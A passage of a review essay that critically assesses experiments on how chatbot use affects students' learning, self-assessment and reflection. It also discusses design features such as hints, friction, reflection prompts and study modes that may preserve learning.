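This is the main experimental evidence for a claim that people now repeat as established fact, and it is weak. Lehmann and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, and its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. An earlier version of the paper used only the 69 students in the second experiment and found a difference of 0.53 points (p = 0.049), so the estimate shrank when the researchers added more people.

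The figure of 2.2 questions is probably also too high. A 20-question test measures learning imperfectly, since students can miss a question they understand or get one right by luck. This noise makes the link between real and perceived learning look weaker than it is. If ratings actually rose by 0.25 points per correct answer instead of 0.154, the same difference in ratings would correspond to only about 1.4 questions.

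A rating on a five-point scale also has no correct value. Nobody can say whether a student whose score rose by five questions should choose 3 or 4, so the experiments show that the two groups used the scale differently but not which group was mistaken. The chatbot users may have rated themselves too high, or the others may have rated themselves too low, as Louis Deslauriers's physics students did after working on problems.

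The timing of the question makes it even harder to call this an illusion. Students rated their progress after the unaided test, and the software had shown them a message each time they solved a question. Many of them probably kept count, since each solved question earned them a euro. So the chatbot users had a good idea of what they could do alone, and still rated their progress higher. They may have been describing a known result more generously, not misjudging their ability.

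For instance, they may have counted the exercises they solved in the lessons. A student who has just seen 18 messages confirming a correct solution has more reason to feel successful than one who has seen 14, even if the chatbot wrote some of the solutions. The earlier version's analysis of perceived learning did not account for the number of solved exercises, so it can't rule this out.

This could also explain why Melumad and Yun's participants felt they had learned less from summaries, since the summaries gave them no exercises to get right. If so, learners overestimate what they learned because they got exercises right with the chatbot's help, and a chatbot that only explains things may not have this effect.

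#### Asking for solutions and asking for explanations

Lehmann and colleagues sorted the messages students sent to the chatbot by purpose. Some asked it to solve an exercise, which the researchers call substitutive use because the chatbot replaces part of the student's own work. Others asked for an explanation, such as what a certain function does, which the researchers call complementary use because the student still does the exercise. Once students could copy and paste, the share of messages asking for solutions rose from 42% to 64%, and the share asking for explanations fell from 31% to 18%.

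Students who asked the chatbot for solutions tended to understand less of what they covered, while those who asked for explanations tended to understand more. The two uses seem to have opposite effects, which may be why access to the chatbot made no difference on average. However, the students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in programming.

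To estimate understanding, the researchers compared the final test scores of students who had solved the same number of exercises in the lessons. If two students had each solved 15, and one then scored 9 on the test and the other 7, the first had presumably understood more. This method works less well for students with a chatbot, because an exercise they pasted into it counts as solved. A student who worked out ten exercises and pasted in five would appear to have covered 15 topics with poor understanding, when he had covered ten well and five hardly at all.

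In a separate study of 113 master's students on two data science courses, Lehmann and colleagues measured how closely each student's homework matched code that ChatGPT had written for the same question. On a grade scale from 0 to 1, handing in code identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question but 0.02 lower on later ones. The researchers then estimated the effect of using ChatGPT from its outages, which happened at more or less random times. In this analysis, the drop in later grades was larger, at 0.06, and the gain on the current question was no longer statistically significant.

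The earlier version of the paper found no significant link between how students used the chatbot, including how often they asked for solutions, and how much they thought they had learned, once it took their actual gains into account. Two students wrote that they had learned nothing because they had relied on ChatGPT too much, so people can at least sometimes notice that a chatbot has done the work for them.

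The two versions of the paper differ on who benefits. In the earlier one, students who had never used Python gained about two questions more with the chatbot than without it, while those with some experience seemed to gain less. But only about 15 of the 69 students had any experience, so this comparison is very uncertain. In the later version, students with low initial scores understood less when they had the chatbot. Both results could be true if a chatbot takes beginners through more topics but leaves them with a weaker grasp of each, though they would still lead a teacher to opposite decisions about giving beginners a chatbot.

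#### Do people who depend on AI feel they learn more?

Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* describes an experiment with 88 university students that researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea reported in 2026. The students read new material, solved problems and reviewed their answers, and the researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o at different stages. Students who used it to solve problems did better on a later test than students who used it only to understand the material.

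Within the problem-solving group, students who relied heavily on AI got lower scores but reported learning more and being more satisfied. The university's announcement attributes this to a "learning illusion", in which AI organises difficult material so neatly that students feel they have understood it all themselves.

Singh and colleagues would predict this pattern, but the researchers randomised only the stage at which students used AI, not how dependent they were on it. *Leveraging Generative AI in Education*, a conference abstract by two members of the team, Lee and Joo, describes a study with 94 participants that compared people by their "pre-existing levels" of dependence on AI. Students who already lean on AI may be weaker at the subject, and people who like a tool tend to report that a session with it went well. Together, these would produce low scores and high satisfaction even if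 students did not overestimate what they had learned.

Students who depend on AI might rate their learning just as highly after an hour with a textbook. The researchers could have checked this by having some students work without AI, but the announcement mentions no such group. It also gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much higher the "much higher" satisfaction was. If the 88 students were spread evenly over the three stages, the finding about dependence comes from about 30 people.

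### How well will I do without it?

A student preparing for an exam most needs to know how well he will do alone. In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support*, Yong, Estey and Nacenta (2026) came close to measuring this with 12 students in a second-year algorithms course at the University of Victoria in Canada.

The students attended three sessions of about 90 minutes, each on a different topic, such as how to find the shortest path through a network. In each session they watched a lecture, wrote a program with help, and took a quiz without help. In one session the help was Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, in another a human tutor, and in the third a website that shows step by step how an algorithm works. The researchers varied the order. One student missed the session with the tutor.

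At the start and end of each session, students also filled in a questionnaire on self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to do a certain kind of task. The maximum score was 133.

| Help | Average quiz score (out of 10) | Average rise in self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Visualisation | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Chatbot | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Students did worst on the quiz after using the chatbot, but their confidence rose more than after working with the tutor. Yong and colleagues call this combination "alarming". The researchers estimate a 97% probability that the tutor led to higher quiz scores than the chatbot, which is fairly strong support for such a small study.

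The evidence for a difference in confidence is weak. The researchers estimate an 82% probability that the chatbot raised self-efficacy more than the tutor did, and they had decided to treat anything below 90% as inconclusive. The figure reached 90% when they excluded sessions in which students never used the available help, but they had not planned that analysis. The visualisation raised confidence the most, and its users did nearly as well as the tutor's, so a large rise in confidence did not in itself indicate poor performance.

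The chatbot may not have caused the rise in confidence. Three of the 12 students never used it, and the group used it only 28 times in total, most often to ask about the programming language's syntax. Students who used it more gained less confidence, whereas one would expect them to gain more if chatbots made people feel more able than they are. A simpler explanation is that writing a program builds confidence whatever help students get, and that asking for help reduces it somewhat. Testing this would require a group that got no help, as Yong and colleagues acknowledge.

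The researchers also could not calculate bias, because they measured students' self-efficacy and did not ask them to predict their quiz scores. They did check whether the students whose confidence rose the most also did best on the quiz, which is a rough test of whether confidence follows knowledge. They found a link after the visualisation sessions. They found no reliable link after the chatbot sessions, but with 12 people they could easily have missed one.

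How students used the chatbot may explain the low scores better than overconfidence does. They asked the tutor 12 times to confirm that something they thought or had written was correct, but never asked the chatbot. When the chatbot replied with code and an explanation, they always looked at the code first and usually ignored the explanation. The student who used the chatbot most eventually asked it to write a whole function, and apologised to the researcher for "doing no learning". Like the two students in Germany, this student did not seem to overestimate how much they had learned.

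People may also pick up confidence from an AI. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a very confident AI remained more confident when they no longer had it. That would be a problem for anyone about to take a test alone, because their confidence came from the chatbot's wording rather than from what they had learned.

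Direct evidence on whether learners overestimate their unaided scores is mixed. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test alone. Every group underestimated its score, with no reliable difference between those who had practised with AI and those who had not (p = 0.219). But they also cite a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam and didn't realise it.

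These results are less contradictory than they seem, because bias is the difference between an estimate and a score, and a change in either can change it. If practising with a chatbot lowers a student's exam mark from 70 to 60 and he expects 70 all along, he has become overconfident because he failed to notice the loss, not because he thinks any better of himself. He would need a way to find out what he can do, such as a practice test without the chatbot, and telling him to be more modest would help little. Writing an explanation gave a small check of this kind to the Chilean students who then lowered their self-ratings.

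### What researchers seldom measure

Few studies address this question, and even the much larger literature on AI in education hardly ever measures whether students judge themselves accurately. Yi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, reviewed 60 studies of metacognition in people learning a foreign language with AI, 56 of them published after the launch of ChatGPT. Only one measured the accuracy of learners' judgments, and it tested a system that diagnoses errors, not a generative one.

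Almost all the other studies asked students about their habits, such as whether they plan and check their work. Two-thirds of the studies since ChatGPT's release relied on these self-reports alone. Self-reports can't reveal overconfidence, because an overconfident student will also overrate himself on the questionnaire. For example, a student who accepts every correction a chatbot suggests, and believes he weighed each one, will report that he monitors his work carefully.

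For the same reason, the mostly positive results in this field are not very reassuring. Of the 16 studies since ChatGPT's release that compared learners with and without AI, 13 found that AI improved metacognition and one found that it made it worse. Yi and colleagues warn against concluding from this that AI does no harm. They say that to detect inflated self-assessment, a study needs at least a comparison without AI, a record of what learners did, and a measure of how accurate their judgments were, and only one study in the review had all three.

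Language learning is also a field where the problem could be severe. Writing was the most common subject, covered in 38 of the 60 studies. A student who revises an essay with a chatbot gets a fluent text but can't easily tell which sentences he could have written alone. Yi and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues in which students with ChatGPT's support improved their essays more than students with other help or none, but did not gain more knowledge or do better on a new task. A student who judged his learning by his essay would have overestimated it.

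Accuracy is easy to measure, but only one study did so. Learners judged how well they had learned each item and then took a test on the same items. The researchers calculated bias by comparing the judgments with the test results. They measured sensitivity with a statistic called gamma, which is based on how often the learner was more confident about the item he got right than the one he got wrong. Gamma runs from −1 to 1. Ben would score 1 because he was surer of all his correct answers than of any of his wrong ones.

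Another study in the review unintentionally collected data that could be used for such a measure. A learner compared his own estimate of his spoken English level with the level the AI had given him. The researchers recorded the comparison but did not calculate the difference.

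## Which designs and habits preserve reflection?

If chatbots can weaken the conditions for reflection, a better-designed chatbot or a better habit might restore them. Singh and colleagues match their proposals to the conditions they took from Dewey:

- For doubt, learners could highlight parts of an answer, which might make them notice gaps in their understanding. A tool could also add "friction", a small amount of work to do before using the answer.
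- For persistence and for connecting ideas, a tool could show a map of linked concepts beside the chat.
- For suspended judgment, a tool could prompt learners to pause and consider other views, or add "provocations", short AI-written critiques of the AI's own suggestions.

They also think that beginners should use AI very little at first, mainly for feedback on their own work, and that educational tools should gradually relax this limit. They tested none of these ideas, but other researchers have tested similar ones.

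### Keeping doubt alive

Unlike a full answer, a hint leaves the question open. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without help.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and not answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimates behind these scores:

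| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and barely changed exam scores. Given the margin of error, its true effect on the exam could range from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two. So GPT Tutor's hints prevented most or all of the harm, but students learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

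The two chatbots differed in more than hints. The researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and when they asked it "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used it may have done worse because it gave them wrong answers.

To check this, Bastani and colleagues looked at whether students lost more on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base tended to get wrong. They estimate that GPT Base would lower exam scores by about 3.5 points even if it never made a mistake, and that its mistakes account for the remaining two points or so. This supports their view that students used the chatbot as a crutch. But the 3.5-point loss is not statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out that wrong answers caused much of the drop in scores. This matters because current chatbots would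 get far more of these problems right.

AI tutors can also improve learning. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which students in a university physics course learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class. This is a demanding comparison, because students usually learn more in active classes than in lectures. But the researchers built the tutor around established teaching practice, so the result doesn't show what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot. The trial also measured how much physics students learned, and they could have learned more without becoming more reflective.

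The Turkish students may have gained less because they were reviewing topics their teachers had already covered, which left less for a tutor to add.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared hints with other kinds of friction. The study randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to a standard chatbot or one of three versions of a system called Deep3. Participants used their chatbot to learn about an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle with coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers.

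One version of Deep3 guided people with hints and gave the solution only if they pressed a button, which most never did. Its users scored well above users of the standard chatbot on the puzzle (d = 1.14). They also scored higher on the concept, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is a large effect, but each group had only about 21 people. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked Deep3's quizzes and summaries, so the hints may not have caused the whole effect.

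### Helping people persist

Singh and colleagues imagine a concept map that would highlight relevant ideas as a learner meets new information. When the student with the broken program asks about his loop, the map might link "positions start at zero" to "counting stops before the last number". Those two facts together explain the bug, so the tool would have made the connection for him. He would do more of the thinking if he had to draw the links himself. Singh and colleagues base their proposal on research into how people organise knowledge, but their paper does not report a test of the tool itself.

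A simpler approach is to leave the full answer available and encourage people to ask for it less often. In Maier and colleagues' August 2026 experiment with fractions, the chatbot gave guidance by default and the full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. The 704 participants each practised ten problems and then solved six alone.

After each practice problem, some participants got written feedback that an LLM generated from their chat. It described how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice next time. For example, someone who had asked for the common denominator and then added the fractions might read that they had practised adding but not finding denominators. The feedback did not tell them how much help to ask for.

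Others earned points based on effort. A correct answer was worth 10 if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if for an intermediate result, and 1 if for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
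| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, where 1 means no effect) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The evidence for both effects is borderline. Both were significant in the registered one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.026 and 0.030), but would narrowly have missed significance in ordinary two-sided tests.

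People were about as likely to ask for at least one full answer with the feedback (about 38%) as with AI alone (39%). But the feedback seems to have made them less likely to do it again. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too about 56% of the time with feedback and about 70% without it. Those who returned to the work after giving up on one problem showed something close to what Dewey meant by persistence.

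The reward had no significant effect on either outcome. It made people use the chatbot less for all purposes, and they seem to have cut back even on requests for guidance, which were not penalised. They also reported more mental effort than people who got feedback. One explanation is that points gave people a reason to avoid the chatbot without helping them see which kind of help would be useful.

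The AI-only group did not do significantly worse than people without AI, which differs from the Turkish result. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer was itself a form of friction. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for it, whereas most of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment mainly asked for answers. If they are right, a small change in a chatbot's default behaviour could matter more than any feedback. But the two studies had different participants and instructions, and nobody in Maier and colleagues' experiment had a chatbot that gave the answer straight away.

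### Helping people suspend judgment

Singh and colleagues take the idea of provocations from Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe one of the Drosos team's tools, a spreadsheet assistant that suggests an action and then adds a short critique. If it suggested ranking job applicants by years of experience, the critique might be that this counts against recent graduates. The critiques led people to pause and think critically before accepting suggestions.

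An objection from the AI supplies the rival view that a single smooth answer leaves out. But it comes from the same source as the answer, and a person might read one objection and assume that the AI has covered all of them. People may have made a similar assumption when they saw uncertainty cues and searched the web less.

Asking a question is another way to make people hesitate. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people got better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. They also cite research suggesting that questions alone can make people more engaged without teaching them more.

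*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) is the most direct test of prompts to reflect. Ren randomly assigned 342 Chinese undergraduates to three groups and gave them all the same 24 multiple-choice problems on logic, data interpretation and the credibility of claims. Everyone first gave an answer and rated their confidence. One group then finalised its answers alone, while the other two consulted ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and could ask up to two follow-up questions.

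Before finalising each answer, participants in one of the ChatGPT groups also had to respond to three prompts by giving their own reason for the answer, identifying which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and stating what would make them reject its recommendation.

| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
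| Final answers correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final confidence (out of 100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Time per problem | Not reported | 86 seconds | 105 seconds |

The prompts cut acceptance of wrong advice by more than a third and added about 18 seconds per problem. Students still followed most of the correct advice, so the prompts did not simply make them distrust ChatGPT.

The benefit for accuracy was much smaller. ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the problems, so the prompts kept students from following wrong advice on seven or eight problems in every hundred. But students got fewer than three more problems right per hundred. On some of the rest, they may have rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer and picked a different wrong one. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had the same trouble when the wording was honest.

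The reported figures are also inconsistent. In the group without prompts, ChatGPT was wrong on about 34 of every 100 problems, and students followed it on 21 of those. They therefore got at most 13 problems right when ChatGPT was wrong. To reach 72 correct answers, they must have agreed with ChatGPT on at least 59 or 60 of the problems it got right. That means they followed its advice at least 80% of the time, but Ren reports 59%. The same calculation for the reflection group gives at least 68%, against a reported 47%. At least one of the published measures must be wrong or differ from its stated definition. Until someone explains the discrepancy or repeats the experiment, the size of the effect is uncertain.

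Another version of Deep3 offered counterarguments, plausible wrong answers and questions about the differences to encourage people to weigh alternatives. Its users did better on the puzzle than those with the standard chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant after Eleftheriou and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.080).

### Do people become better judges of what they know?

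A design can protect learning without making people better at judging how much they have learned. In the Turkish experiment, students who had practised with GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor did no better than the textbook group but believed they had done significantly better. *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, from Knowledge at Wharton, adds that even high achievers were too optimistic.

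The hint-giving GPT Tutor removed the loss in learning, but students still overestimated how much they had learned. This makes sense if they judged their learning by their practice scores, which the tutor had more than doubled. A school therefore can't find out whether a tutor works by asking students whether they learned from it.

Maier and colleagues designed their feedback to help people see how using AI affected their skills. People who received it asked for fewer answers, but it had no significant effect on how accurately they predicted their test scores or on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps they asked for fewer answers because they knew the software was tracking their requests, not because they had realised how little they were practising. Testing a message that only reported the number of requests would help to tell these explanations apart.

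The third version of Deep3 is more promising. After explaining an idea, it asked users to explain it in their own words, commented on their answers and sometimes asked them to try again. On the concept task, these users rated their understanding at 4.32 out of 5 (86%) and scored 2.36 out of 3 (79%). Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 (93%) but scored only 1.90 (63%).

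Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining produced the closest match between perceived and actual understanding. The match came mostly from higher test scores and less from lower self-ratings, and the difference in scores was not significant after correction (p = 0.073). The match is also approximate, because a rating of 4 out of 5 has no exact equivalent on a three-point test. Still, the result fits older research on the illusion of explanatory depth.

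### What happens when the answer is one click away?

Companies have built similar ideas into their chatbots. ChatGPT has a Study Mode, Gemini has Guided Learning and Claude has a Learning Mode. Maier and colleagues say all three emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. They cite the companies' announcements, which describe what the modes are for but are not evidence that they work.

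Trials of other tutors are only indirect evidence about study modes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory randomised trial in British schools of LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. Human tutors reviewed its messages and approved the vast majority without changes, which suggests the replies were sound. But the trial gave only limited evidence about longer-term learning. A pupil using a study mode at home has no tutor checking the messages, and can switch to an ordinary chat when the questions become tiresome.

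Many students would probably skip a study mode if it were optional. A survey of STEM students cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* found that 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. An optional study mode may mostly attract the first group, who need it less.

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed what students typed in 500 conversations containing 12,650 messages. They used language models to score how far students explored ideas, sought answers or resisted guidance. GPT-5's scores for individual exchanges agreed fairly well with human judgments.

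Some of the conversations were with optional tutors that teachers had designed for sustained discussion. Students often didn't use these tutors until they were under pressure, and 59% of a semester's use fell in a single exam week. In a computer science course that encouraged them to use an AI assistant for all their work, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word.

Kobler and colleagues conclude that how a course introduces a tool matters more than the tool's design or what students prefer. The data can't fully support this, because the courses differed in several ways at once. For example, the assistant in the computer science course was unrestricted, whereas the optional tutors asked guiding questions and would have responded to a pasted assignment with a question.

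A closer comparison is between two AI tutors used in the same biochemistry course. One asked questions but gave the answer if a student pressed for it, and its conversations averaged 9 messages. The other kept to questions until the student showed some understanding, and its conversations averaged 14.5. The number of messages alone can't show whether students thought more in the longer conversations or just needed more attempts to get past the questions.

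Strict limits have other drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker students and made them more dependent on the system, and another study in which students got around optional restrictions. A tutor that never gives the answer may therefore drive away a beginner who has been stuck for an hour. One that gives the answer after a real attempt would be closer to productive failure.

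### Is the friction worth it?

The Deep3 experiment did not find clear evidence that people dislike friction, which is the obvious objection to it. The four groups did not differ significantly in workload, trust or their ratings of the experience. The version that asked people to weigh alternatives had the highest average rating for mental demand but the lowest for frustration.

These results are only mildly reassuring. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in workload. The participants had also volunteered for a single session of less than an hour, and some were recruited through the researchers' personal contacts. Someone using the same chatbot the night before an essay is due would probably be less patient.

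Friction also takes time. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that people who had to explain the concept finished faster than those with the standard chatbot, but the sign of their statistic implies that the group that explained it took longer, as one would expect given the extra step.

Reflecting on each answer becomes harder to justify as chatbots improve. At the rates in Ren's experiment, the prompts would add about 30 minutes per 100 problems and keep students from following seven or eight wrong answers, or about four minutes per error prevented. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and the prompts worked just as well, they would prevent only about one such error per 100 problems, or 27 minutes per error prevented. That might be worthwhile for questions about medicine but not about a printer.

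This calculation counts only errors. A learner may also gain from the thinking, even when the chatbot was right, but Ren did not test whether students learned anything lasting.

Experts gain less than beginners from a chatbot's questions, but answering them takes just as much effort. A programmer who has written thousands of loops and wants a missing bracket fixed learns nothing from being asked what the loop is for. Singh and colleagues warn, though, that even experts need to keep practising. Making the full answer available on request is a reasonable compromise because an expert can ask for it in a few words. A chatbot could also adjust to the person, but it would have to work out who is a beginner, and a student in a hurry might claim to be an expert.

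People may also learn to click past prompts such as "What would make you reject this answer?" without reading them, as they do with cookie notices. Signs of this appear even within a single session. The version of Deep3 that raised alternatives offered about 2.5 quizzes per task, but people answered only 0.8 per task. Ren's students had three demanding prompts but spent only 18 seconds longer on each problem, so many of them probably gave very short responses. Those prompts still helped, at least over 24 problems.

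People may keep reading feedback on their own behaviour for longer than they would a fixed question, because its content changes. Maier and colleagues give the example of a chatbot telling a student that it has just solved their fifth integration problem that week and has made the same choice for them each time. But their participants saw feedback on only ten problems, too few to show whether people would still read it after a month.

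#### Would learners choose the version that teaches them less?

Companies have little reason to offer a better tutor if users prefer a worse one. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry about this because people who had to explain ideas rated their own understanding lower than users of the other versions rated theirs. People may abandon a tool that makes them feel less clever for one that doesn't. Many students who liked Deep3 also seemed unlikely to give up the chatbots they already used.

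But effective designs don't always feel worse. GPT Tutor's hints let users solve many more practice problems, which is enjoyable, and these users thought they had done especially well on the exam. They therefore had no obvious reason to prefer GPT Base. Users are most likely to reject designs that show them their mistakes, such as those that ask them to explain an idea back to the chatbot or take a test without it.

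User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between designs. Kobler and colleagues found that satisfaction did not correlate with their measures of educational use in a separate set of conversations where students rated each reply.

Schools are in a better position than companies because they can choose a tool for what it teaches. They can also change what students gain from using it. In the Turkish experiment, practice counted towards students' final grades, which gave them a reason to take answers from GPT Base. Grading only the unaided exam might have made them use GPT Base differently. Singh and colleagues say that tests reward the kind of formulaic work that AI does well.

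### Habits that need no special tool

People can copy some of these designs with an ordinary chatbot. The student with the broken program could commit to an answer first, ask only for a hint, question the reply before accepting it, or explain the bug afterwards without help. The evidence for these habits differs, partly because some protect against wrong answers and others help with learning.

According to research on productive failure, answering first helps people learn, at least when the problem teaches a concept. But it is not enough to protect them from bad advice. All of Ren's students answered first, and those without the prompts still accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. They might have accepted even more if they had gone straight to ChatGPT, but no group did that. An initial answer may help most when it includes a reason. If a student writes only "it's the division,"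 the answer is easy to drop when ChatGPT disagrees. Adding "because 43.3 is too low" gives the student something to compare with the reply.

The Turkish experiment supports asking for hints, although its chatbot enforced the habit. The evidence is weaker when people decide for themselves, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Maier and colleagues found that people's odds of solving a test problem were 32% lower for each additional 10 percentage points of practice problems on which they took the full answer, but warn that differences in earlier ability could explain part of this association.

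A student who relies on willpower has to resist the answer every time. He can make this easier by telling the chatbot at the start not to give a solution until he has made two attempts. He could still ask for the solution sooner, but the small obstacle of having to ask may have been enough to stop most people in the fractions experiment.

Questioning a reply before accepting it has the most direct experimental support as a defence against wrong answers, though there are doubts about Ren's figures. People can ask themselves "What was my own reason?" and "What would change my mind?" without any software. But the website made Ren's students respond before they could continue, and someone working alone can skip the questions. The habit also depends on what the person knows, because a student who doesn't know what evidence would look like can't tell which part of an explanation rests on it.

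The best way to test a feeling of understanding is to explain the idea afterwards without help. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite older studies in which students who explained material to themselves did better on tests, and prompting children to explain mathematics problems improved their understanding more than extra practice did. Their own results also suggest that explaining helps, but are too uncertain to add much evidence.

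However, the student has to write the explanation without looking at the chatbot's answer. One participant in the Deep3 experiment described scrolling up to the chatbot's answer to check that an explanation was right. Checking afterwards gives useful feedback, but someone who looks first may only be rewording the text on the screen. The student should close the chat, write down why the loop stopped one mark early, and predict what the original program would print if the list had a fourth mark. Then he can add the mark and run the program.
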